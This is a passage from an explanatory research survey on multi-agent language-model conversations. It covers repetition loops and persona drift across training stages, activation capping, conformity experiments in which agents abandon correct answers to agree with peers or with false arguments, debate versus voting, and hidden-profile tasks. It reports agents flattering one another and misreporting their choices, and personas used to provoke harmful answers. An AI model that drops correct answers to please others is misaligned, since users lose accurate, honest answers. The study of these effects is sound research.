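Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, produced the worst loops. One copy thanked its partner for the kind offer and said it was there to assist, ten times in the same words. An early version repeated bullet points about safety policy and added a growing chain of postscripts, with "No pressure!" in one and "I'm here for you!" in the next. By step 6,000 of this stage, every conversation ended in exact repetition. The models had not yet had any preference training, but they were already offering help with no user present, as the missing-user explanation predicts.

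The next stage was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The conversations became more varied and included programming tutorials and a fantasy story in which glowing grass spreads through a village and people recover lost memories.

Early in the last training stage, reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the light organs of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of five conversations had turned "zen", with leaf emoji and lines such as "Just being. Together." The post labels this stage as training with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks the answers. Flattery has no obvious way to earn rewards from such a program, so a tendency to please people probably doesn't explain this particular ending.

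These findings rest on about five conversations per checkpoint. The examples also mix two versions of OLMo, one of which reasons before answering. The post describes no clear attractor in the finished models, only varied subjects and some farewell loops.

A reader's calculation supports the first part of the story. Repetitive text takes up less space when a program compresses it, so a high compression ratio suggests loops. These are the ratios for the larger reasoning version of OLMo 3:

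| Stage | Compression ratio in each run |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | 17, 24, 43, 54 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | 23, 35, 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 10,790 | 21, 30 |
| After preference training | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 100, 400 and 750 | 15, 15, 17 |
| Finished model | 17 |

The four runs at step 1,000 vary too much for any single figure to mean much. But 12 of the 13 runs from supervised fine-tuning, including four at other steps, had higher ratios than any later version. The ratio also fell in the older OLMo 2, from 20 after fine-tuning to 17 after preference training. Preference training seems to have reduced repetition in both models. It may also have increased agreement, but nobody counted that.

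### Leaving the assistant persona, or getting stuck in it

The experimenter guessed that long conversations weaken the effect of assistant training, so that the model falls back on the habits of a base model. The early OLMo loops looked somewhat like that, and the base models that Maiti and colleagues connected did fall into repetition. But GPT-5.2's contracts look like the work of a model that keeps acting as an assistant and can't stop, and the experimenter suspected that there were other causes too.

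Persona drift is a model's movement away from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured it in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activations for these roles to the average for the default assistant. A reply's position along this axis shows how much the model is acting as its usual assistant.

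When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to claim to be someone else. When they pushed further, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose. In base models, pushing toward the assistant end made text about a spiritual or religious purpose less common, so the contrast between assistants and mystics seems to predate chat training.

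Models also moved along the axis without being pushed. Lu and colleagues had another model play a user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for code or help with writing kept the assistant near its usual position, while emotional troubles and philosophical questions about AI moved it away. The user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A user who asks for a checklist therefore pulls the model back toward the assistant end. When there is no user and the model's partner has drifted into talk of consciousness, the partner's messages are the kind that move the model further away.

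GPT-5.2's copies, by contrast, exchanged bounded tasks, edits and requests for details, and messages like these keep a model in the assistant persona. Models may therefore drift into spiritual bliss when they leave that persona, and into endless procedure when they stay in it without a user to help. Nobody appears to have measured both kinds of conversation on the axis, but GPT-4o can produce either. It wrote bullet points after the ordinary openings, but pages about sanctuary and stillness when a reader started from an already mystical persona.

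If the two failures lie in opposite directions, one remedy will not fix both. Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping, which keeps activations from falling below a typical level on the axis. When prompts used a persona to provoke harmful answers, capping reduced those answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. It might well prevent bliss, but it would probably not help a model that is already too much of an assistant.

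Drift from the persona does not always harm the work. *ContextEcho* (Ding et al., 2026) studied long coding sessions and found that drift could help a model continue a task that used tools, but in plain chat it led the model to break formatting rules and write longer answers.

### Which causes explain which failure

The missing user best explains the drift into procedure. It accounts for the requests for details, the offers of options and the plans made for nobody. OLMo produced the most basic form of this behavior before preference training. However, the evidence is a few dozen transcripts, mostly of conversations without a task. The missing user explains less about agent teams, which have a goal but nobody to tell them that a plan is good enough. It also doesn't explain why Claude Haiku comments on the conversation so much more than other models in the same debates.

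Preference training and feedback together explain politeness better. Experiments support the first step, in which training on human preferences teaches models to agree with users. The transcripts are consistent with agents then amplifying each other's warmth, but measurements so far show only that agents become more alike, which is a weaker result. Early agreement probably also comes partly from preference training, although an agent outnumbered by the others faces added pressure to agree.

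The return to base-model habits remains conjecture, as does a learned taste for templates. OLMo's late turn to silence has no good explanation yet.

Training can also reduce the drift. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* contrasts the habit in its title with the more usual pattern of the conversation with Kimi, in which Sonnet 4 went along with every escalation. Sonnet 4.5 broke off its rite with Grok. These are single transcripts with different partners, but they are consistent with Anthropic's counts, in which blissful endings disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. The counts don't show which part of training caused the change or whether Anthropic intended it.

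Interrupting a loop is also only half a remedy. Sonnet 4.5 suggested stopping, but it had no question to go back to.

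## Why agents abandon correct answers to agree

Training on human preferences makes a model more likely to agree with its partner. In a group, an agent may also see that all the others agree on a different answer. Solomon Asch put people in this position in the 1950s. A participant sat with several actors posing as participants, and each in turn said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People rarely get this wrong alone, but in some rounds all the actors gave the same wrong answer.

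In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 participants, using five actors in each group. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, which matches Asch's results. The rate fell to 25% when money was at stake and was 38% when the group judged political statements instead of lines. A larger share of people give way at least once, as 59% did in a replication with 76 students that *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes.

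People may give in to a group to avoid standing out, or because they take the others' answers as evidence that their own is wrong. To separate these motives, experimenters let some participants answer in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out a weakness in the usual method, which is that the people who answer in private are not the same people who answer in public. Experiments on agents avoid this problem, because a program can run the same agent several times from exactly the same point.

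### Six agents with the same wrong answer

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, an agent version of Asch's experiment with 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. The tested model answers first alone, then after six other agents whose answers the researchers control. In some conditions, the six have a record of being all right or all wrong in earlier rounds. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

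The table gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong in the group.

| Model | Six wrong answers | Six wrong answers, after a record of right ones | Six right answers, after a record of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 40% | 28% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 29% | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 15% | 43% |

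In the last column, the model abandoned its correct answer even though the other six agents agreed with it, apparently because it distrusted them. Weng and colleagues call this a conformity rate too, but it measures something close to the opposite. The first two columns, which average 24% and 31%, are the real counterpart of Asch's experiment, though they count any wrong answer, including one that none of the other agents gave.

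Models also followed the group when it was right. Qwen 2 72B corrected 56% of its mistakes when the six others gave the right answer, about twice the rate at which it followed them when they were wrong. The much smaller Qwen 2 7B followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right (99%) or wrong (95%).

The group had more influence when it had a longer record of right answers. Llama 3 70B adopted the group's wrong answer on 34% of questions after one earlier round and on 44% after five. The number of agents that agreed had a larger effect, but this was measured in a different condition, where the majority was right and Llama distrusted it. There, reducing the majority from six agents to three cut Llama's error rate from 70% to 33%.

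One dissenter raised Qwen 2 72B's error rate from about 30% to 40% in the trusted-group condition, whereas in experiments with people, one dissenter makes a majority much easier to resist. The dissenter gave the right answer this time but had been wrong in every earlier round, which was some reason to ignore it.

Asking the agents why they gave way doesn't establish the reason. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 answers that had changed in the group's direction or under its influence. Llama 3 70B reported being influenced by the others in 63% of its cases, and Qwen 2 72B in 3%.

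### Debates that lower accuracy

The agents in BenchForm state answers without arguing for them. In multi-agent debate, agents also give reasons, which should help a correct minority. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this with groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used Du and colleagues' debate procedure and compared each group's majority vote before the debate with its vote after two rounds.

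| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4% | 33.6 → 24.4% | 43.6 → 46.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0% | 82.6 → 81.0% | 93.6 → 94.6% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4% | 82.8 → 80.8% | 93.4 → 93.0% |
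| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4% | 65.8 → 58.8% | 90.2 → 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8% | 40.0 → 28.0% | 61.0 → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes are smaller than the margin of error, but the losses in groups with Mistral, the weakest model, are often large. Three copies of Mistral scored 24% on the exam questions after debating, about the same as guessing among four options. The group with one of each model gained nearly 6 points on the same questions but still finished far below the 83% that GPT-4o mini scored alone.

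Each change in the table is the share of questions where the vote turned from wrong to right, minus the share where it turned from right to wrong. On the exam questions, the change was −12 per 100 questions for one Llama with two Mistrals and +3 for one GPT with two Llamas. Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents and found that, overall, they changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

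A group that starts with mostly right answers has more of them to lose, so these counts don't prove that agents prefer agreement to truth. Suppose agents hold 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If they abandon 5% of the right answers and correct 15% of the wrong ones, they lose four right answers and gain three. Accuracy falls even though the agents were three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

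The debate prompt may also have encouraged agents to change their answers, since it asked them to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer. Wynn and colleagues tried a different prompt that promised agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximize it. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases increased them. Money did help Franzen and Mader's participants, but unlike the agents, they could actually benefit from it.

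### Degeneration of thought

Much of the early interest in debate came from the opposite worry, that a model working alone will stick to a wrong answer. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) described "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects on it, even if the answer is wrong.

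One example is a puzzle that asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because traveling around the large circle adds a turn to the three suggested by the ratio of the circumferences. A model reflecting alone checked its formula and arithmetic and kept the obvious answer of three. In a debate, an opponent pointed out the missing turn and persuaded the judge.

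Liang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 puzzles with similar traps. It scored 26% alone, 27.5% with reflection, 29.5% when they took the most common of several independent answers, and 37% with debate. Debate therefore helped more than voting, but they had instructed one debater to disagree with the other. When agents are instead asked to update their answers in light of everyone's advice, they have no such opponent, which may explain why Wynn and colleagues found so little benefit from debate.

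The 2023 experiments already showed that longer and larger debates can give worse results. Translation quality was highest after the first round and fell when further rounds were forced. Human ratings fell from 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters to 3.49 with four. Requiring the debaters to disagree on every point also worked less well than milder disagreement.

### What an agent does on a second try

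An agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded or may have conformed, but it might also have changed the answer anyway if asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by running the same agents under three conditions.

Five copies of GPT-4o independently answered 4,900 difficult exam questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again in three runs. It saw only its own earlier answer in one run, the other copies' answers in another, and their answers with reasons in the third. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs to compare.

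Agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing anyone else's. They changed 47% after seeing the others' answers and 51% after seeing their reasons as well. Without the first condition, researchers would attribute all the changes in the other two conditions to the group.

Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to another copy's answer when it saw what the others had chosen. This happened in 960 of 3,277 cases, or 29%. In another 487 cases, the agent switched only after reading the reasons.

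| When the agent changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after reading their reasons | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The first row is evidence against a broad version of degeneration of thought, because a model reconsidering alone changed its answer often and usefully. Copies of GPT-4o disagreed on these questions, so the model was probably unsure of many answers. Liang and colleagues instead chose puzzles that make a wrong answer look obvious, and a model may well get stuck on those.

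The last row is disappointing for debate because agents that resisted the bare answers but yielded to reasons did slightly more harm than good. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues gave agents a wrong answer from a single peer, in cases chosen because agents seemed likely to give way. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65% of the time when the peer merely asserted it, 78% when the peer added generic text that solved nothing, and 87% when the peer added a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it less often, at 24%, 12% and 37% in the same three conditions. The longer messages may have been persuasive partly because of their length.

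Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they exchanged reasons. Exchanging reasons corrected 107 majority votes but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

The 29% is uncertain. Hao and colleagues tested each agent's stability only once, and an agent that kept its answer in that run might have changed it in another without any influence from the others. Because the others were copies of the same model, a random change would often have matched an answer one of them had given. Other models also differed widely when reconsidering alone, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash changing 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus 74%. Qwen changed only 48% when it saw the others' answers.

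### When it is rational to follow the majority

Even an agent that sees no reasons can be right to follow the majority, because other agents' answers are evidence. Consider a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. One agent, right 80% of the time, says yes. Four others, each right 70% of the time, say no. If their errors are independent, the two possibilities have these probabilities:

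The four are right and the one is wrong: 0.7⁴ × 0.2 = 0.048

The four are wrong and the one is right: 0.3⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0065

The probability that the answer is no is therefore 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.0065), or 88%. The lone agent should give way, even though it is more reliable than any other agent.

Now suppose the four all rely on the same source, such as the invented survey report in Becker and colleagues' debate about fighting at school. They are then always right or wrong together, so their four answers carry the weight of one:

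The four are right and the one is wrong: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The four are wrong and the one is right: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The probability that the majority is right falls to 37%, so the lone agent should keep its answer. The four-to-one vote and each agent's accuracy are the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only the answers can't tell them apart.

Copies of one model presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, following the others still helped slightly. Agents whose answer no other copy shared abandoned about 67 right answers after seeing the others' choices, but corrected about 107 wrong ones. That net gain of 40 accounts for most of the overall gain of 54 in the table's middle row, so the agents under the most pressure to conform also benefited most from conforming.

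The agents also showed some judgment about whom to follow. In 250 cases where an agent had a wrong answer, Hao and colleagues controlled what four peers told it. The agent ended up right 14% of the time when one peer was right and three agreed on a wrong answer, and 89% of the time when three were right and one was wrong. With two peers on each side, it chose the right answer 61% of the time, more often than it would have by only counting votes.

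But following the other copies can correct an agent's mistake only if at least one of them is right. In about half of the cases where an agent was wrong and kept its answer when reconsidering alone, none of the other copies had the right answer.

A majority of weaker models is also a poor guide. GPT-4o mini answered 83% of Wynn and colleagues' exam questions correctly, and Mistral 34%. Suppose two Mistral agents agree on one answer and a GPT agent gives another. If errors are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, GPT is about six times as likely to be right as the two Mistrals. The debate prompt gave no information about the other agents' reliability, so GPT had to infer it from their arguments.

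Telling agents to be more independent therefore also makes them less likely to adopt helpful answers. Hao and colleagues gave agents this instruction in the 20% of cases where a program predicted they were most likely to adopt another agent's answer. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### Agreeing before the internal state has caught up

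An agent's stated answer may also change before its internal state does. In October 2026, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues studied this in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, using two copies of the same model that discussed questions of opinion, such as whether an AI should charge for solving world hunger. The researchers assigned the copies opposing views but allowed them to change their minds. Each message ended with a choice of A or B, which the program removed before passing the message to the other copy.

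The researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that separated turns where the copies agreed from turns where they disagreed. In single conversations, this measure was too erratic to be useful, reversing on more than half of the turns, so they pooled many conversations.

Stated agreement followed a simple pattern in the pooled data. If *b* is the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees on the next turn, and *a* is the chance that an agreeing pair falls out again, the share of pairs that agree after *t* turns is:

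*p*(*t*) = *b*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*)

With *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.1, for example, 30% of pairs agree after one turn, 48% after two and 69% after five, and the share levels off at 75%. The formula missed the observed rates by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a constant rate. The formula doesn't include argument quality, so a rising rate of agreement is not evidence that the arguments are getting better. Gemma 4 was an exception to the general trend, with 61% of its conversations ending in disagreement.

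Simhi and colleagues measured the lag by comparing the activations of copies that had just switched to agreeing with those of copies that had agreed from the start. The two groups were clearly distinguishable on the turn of the switch and became more alike over the next three turns. This is consistent with agents saying they agree before they adopt the new view. But a copy that had switched still had its old view in its instructions and the earlier argument in its transcript, which could produce the same difference.

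The agents' stated choices can also contradict their arguments. In a published example with Ministral 3, both copies argued from the beginning for charging $200 an hour, but one chose the option to work for free. On the next turn, its partner praised the argument for charging and then also chose to work for free. Some apparent changes of opinion may therefore be mistakes in the letter an agent gives as its final choice.

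Simhi and colleagues also report that Qwen and Gemma used more hedging phrases after changing their minds. The list of phrases includes "I stand corrected" and "convinced me", which an agent would naturally use to announce a change, so the increase is weak evidence of lingering doubt.

### Telling deliberation from imitation

Activations are available only for open models, and many real questions have no answer key. A framework from researchers mostly at Virginia Tech tries to judge a debate from its transcript alone. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, have each agent state a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round. A judge model scores the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1. The framework then calculates four measures:

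- **Engagement** is the average size of agents' changes in position, with each change multiplied by its reasoning score. It is low if agents never move or move without good reasons.
- **Responsiveness** measures how often agents move toward the others' average position from the previous round, again weighted by reasoning.
- **Influence asymmetry** gives an agent credit when another moves toward its position. It is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it.
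- **Balance** is high if positions converge gradually, and low if they collapse at once or keep swinging back and forth.

Balance compares the largest single drop in disagreement with the total drop:

balance = (1 − largest drop / total drop) × (1 − reversals / (rounds − 2))

Suppose the spread of positions falls from 1.6 to 0 over five rounds. If it falls by 0.4 in each round after the first, balance is 1 − 0.4/1.6, or 0.75. If the whole drop comes in the second round, balance is 0. A group would also score 0 if one agent found a decisive argument in the second round and the others immediately recognized it, so a low score is a reason to read the transcript but doesn't prove that the discussion went badly.

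Pitre and colleagues checked the measures by instructing agents to misbehave. A dominant agent mainly affected influence asymmetry, and early collapse mainly affected balance. Agents told to agree without evidence reduced engagement by 64% but responsiveness by only 31%. Imitation is the hardest failure to detect with these measures, because an imitator moves toward the group as a persuaded agent would. Only the judge's reasoning score distinguishes the two, and a fluent justification for giving way might earn a high score.

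Human readers compared pairs of debates about city planning and politics. The average of the process measures correctly predicted which debate they preferred 70 to 75% of the time, while whether the agents had reached consensus predicted it little better than chance. However, the readers had been told to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which explains some of the match.

A test on 100 exam questions is more informative because the questions have right answers. When the initial majority was wrong, groups with high process scores recovered in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for groups with low scores. This doesn't show that better discussion caused the recovery, because a group can't correct a wrong majority unless some agents change their answers, and engagement counts exactly those changes.

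## When discussion does better than a vote

A group can answer a question without discussion if each agent answers alone and a program picks the most common answer. This takes less compute than a debate and avoids process talk, compliments and conformity. A fair test of discussion therefore compares its result with a vote on the agents' first answers, not just with a single agent's answer.

Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose a question has two possible answers and three agents are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

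0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The same calculation for other groups gives these chances that the majority is right:

| Each agent is right | 3 agents | 5 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 15% |

The last row shows that when members tend to be wrong, voting makes the group wrong even more often. With more than two options, though, the right answer only has to be the most common one. If 40% of answers are right and three wrong options get 20% each, a large enough group will almost certainly choose correctly. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves more generally that even a small lead for the right answer makes a large group nearly always right.

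The table assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which copies of one model rarely achieve. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, use a standard formula to convert three correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2 × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if knowing whether one agent is right doesn't help predict whether another is, and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. At 0.5, three agents are equivalent to one and a half independent agents.

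### Why talk can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. They tested nine debate setups, combining three ways of connecting the agents with two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy for each model, with only the best of the nine setups shown for debate.

| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
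|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%, so debate neither helped nor hurt Qwen on average.

To explain this, Choi and colleagues model each agent as something like an urn of colored balls. If an agent's urn holds ten balls, six of them for the right answer, the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. Five agents with identical urns answer, and each then adds one ball to its urn for every answer given, including its own. On average, three of the five new balls are for the right answer, so the new share is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), still 60%. The share may rise or fall on a particular question, but the expected share never changes, and mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

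This result assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, and that the agent gives every answer equal weight, whatever reasons come with it. If right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones, three right answers out of five would raise the share to 12/18, or 67%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to confidence. If agents are more confident when they are right, and others give confident answers more weight, beliefs should drift toward the truth.

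Real agents respond to each other's reasoning, not just their answers. In work by Batra and colleagues, seeing only a peer's reasoning moved copies of Qwen 3.5 9B about twice as far toward the peer's answer as seeing only the answer did. This violates the second assumption, but it helps the group only if right answers come with more persuasive reasons. They don't always, since false arguments swayed GPT-4o in the experiment by Hao and colleagues.

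Even a debate that leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged can make the group less accurate, because the agents' answers are no longer independent. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time, and debate makes them unanimous without changing that figure. The group is now right 60% of the time, whereas a vote before the debate would have been right 68% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same loss of independence helps, raising the group's accuracy from 32% to 40%. Choi and colleagues' arithmetic results resemble the first case. A single copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time and voting raised this to 99%, but the whole gain was lost after debate.

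Batra and colleagues measured both effects in groups of three copies of a model. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma models. The gain for a Llama model was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Debate also produced unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 points more often than having the agents reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

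So these debates corrected just enough errors to make up for the lost independence. They also removed disagreement, which is often the only visible sign that an answer is doubtful. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round.

### Why similar models settle on the majority's answer

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analyze what happens when agents treat each other's messages as evidence. In their framework, an agent first infers the idea behind a question and then answers from that idea. The idea may be the correct reading of the question or a common misconception. Every message the agent reads changes the odds between them:

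new odds = old odds × (how much likelier the message is under one idea than under the other)

Suppose an agent favors the correct idea over a misconception by 10 to 1, and a certain wrong answer is twice as likely under the misconception as under the correct idea. After three agents give that answer, the odds are 10 to 8. After a fourth gives it, they are 10 to 16, and the agent switches to the misconception, though the fourth message contained nothing new.

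Estornell and Liu prove that repeated answers eventually outweigh all other input, including the question. If all the agents are copies of one model, adding more of them makes it less and less likely that another round will change the favored idea. The group's expected accuracy also falls as more agents share a misconception. Estornell and Liu point out that different models may share misconceptions too, because their training data overlap.

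The proofs assume that messages affect an agent's reply only by changing which idea it infers. They also treat every message as fresh evidence, even if one agent has copied another. Some of the results hold only as the number of agents or repeated answers grows without limit, so they don't show what six agents will do. In the same framework, one good argument can outweigh many repetitions. If a calculation is a thousand times as likely under the correct idea as under the wrong one, it takes ten of those repeated wrong answers to cancel it. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues start from a similar framework and prove that debate can beat a majority vote under further conditions.

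In Estornell and Liu's own experiments, debate mostly did better, but they compared it with a single model rather than a vote. Debate among six copies of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%. A vote might have done as well. If no two wrong answers matched, two right answers out of six would be enough to win, and six independent agents would give at least two right answers 92% of the time. An actual vote would probably score lower, because some questions are hard for every copy. But without that comparison, we can't credit the 35-point rise to the discussion.

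### Facts that no vote can pool

In all these experiments, every agent has the same information. When agents know different things, a vote may be useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent can only put the chance of a match at 50%. Combining any number of these estimates still gives 50%, but if one agent names its connector, the other can tell whether they match.

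The psychologists Stasser and Titus studied a harder version in 1985, the hidden profile. The group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone, while the facts they all share favor a wrong answer. The human groups that chose a job candidate with a language model as facilitator faced a task of this kind. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on facts only one member had, and were less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had every fact.

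*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a test for agents made up of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All four know the facts in the middle column, and each also knows one of the four facts on the right.

| Destination | Everyone knows | Only one agent knows each fact |
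|---|---|---|
| West City | Hotels have supplies. The way there is a bridge. | The river is just below the bridge. A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| East Town | It has a shelter and volunteers. The way there is a tunnel. | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. A large fire blocks the truck. |
| North Hill | The school lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails, but there is also a driveway. | |

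The high river alone doesn't rule out the bridge, and the agent that knows about the dam may not know that the river is already high. Together the two facts show that the bridge will flood. The truck and the fire rule out the tunnel in the same way, which leaves North Hill, the option that looks worst on the shared facts. The agents don't know that their information differs.

On three such tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly less than 1% of the time before discussion and 23% afterwards. A single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts was right 73% of the time. People improved from 13% to 39% after discussion, and those given all the facts were right 60% of the time. Across 15 models and the full set of tasks, groups averaged 30% after discussion, and single agents with all the facts averaged 81%.

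Li and colleagues present this as a failure, which it is compared with the 81%. But the models' accuracy before discussion was between 8% and 22%, so for most of them discussion was better than voting on first answers. A vote does badly on these tasks by design, because the researchers generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that its agents usually got wrong with partial information and right with all of it.

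The agents failed mainly because they didn't share their facts. When a program made every agent disclose everything in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also reached 80% when each agent had to share one or two facts and give a reason against the leading option before anyone voted. Telling the agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 47% on the three original tasks.

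Disagreement for its own sake had mixed effects. Telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1 from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 31%.

### When a correct minority can grow

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a model meant to predict when dissent will correct a group whose majority is wrong. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, which can differ. An agent withholds dissent when it states the majority's answer in public but gives a different one when asked in private. It internalizes the majority's answer when its private answer changes to match as well.

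In each round, an agent sees the public answers of several others and follows these rules:

- If the majority agrees with its private answer, it states that answer.
- If the majority disagrees, it states the majority's answer with probability *c*. In that case, it also adopts this answer privately with probability *a*.
- Otherwise it states its own answer. An agent that states its own answer may then reconsider, with a probability of ρ times the share of visible answers that contradict it. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability *r*.

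Now suppose that nearly every agent is wrong, and follow the few that are privately right. Each of them faces a wrong majority. For every such agent in one round, the expected number in the next has three parts:

1. With probability *c* the agent states the majority's answer, and it keeps its right private answer with probability 1 − *a*. This contributes *c*(1 − *a*).
2. With probability 1 − *c* it speaks up. Everything it sees contradicts it, so it reconsiders with probability ρ and ends up wrong with probability 1 − *r*. This contributes (1 − *c*)(1 − ρ(1 − *r*)).
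3. When it speaks up, it also causes some wrong agents to reconsider, and on average ρ*r* of them become right. This contributes (1 − *c*)ρ*r*.

The second and third parts add up to (1 − *c*)(1 + ρ(2*r* − 1)). Mansuri and colleagues write γ for ρ(2*r* − 1) and call it net correction, because it is the rate at which reconsidering makes agents right minus the rate at which it makes them wrong. The sum of all three parts is then:

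growth factor = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

The correct minority grows if this is above 1, which means that voiced dissent corrects agents faster than the majority absorbs them. The two rates balance at a critical value of *c*:

*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

With *a* = 0.5, ρ = 1 and *r* = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and *c*\* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. At *c* = 0.4, the growth factor is 1 − 0.2 + 0.36 = 1.16, so the correct minority grows by 16% a round. At *c* = 0.7, the factor is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, so the minority shrinks by 17% a round.

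These percentages ignore a delay. In the full equations, agents respond to what others said in the previous round, which makes the long-run rates about 11% growth and about 13% shrinkage but leaves the threshold the same.

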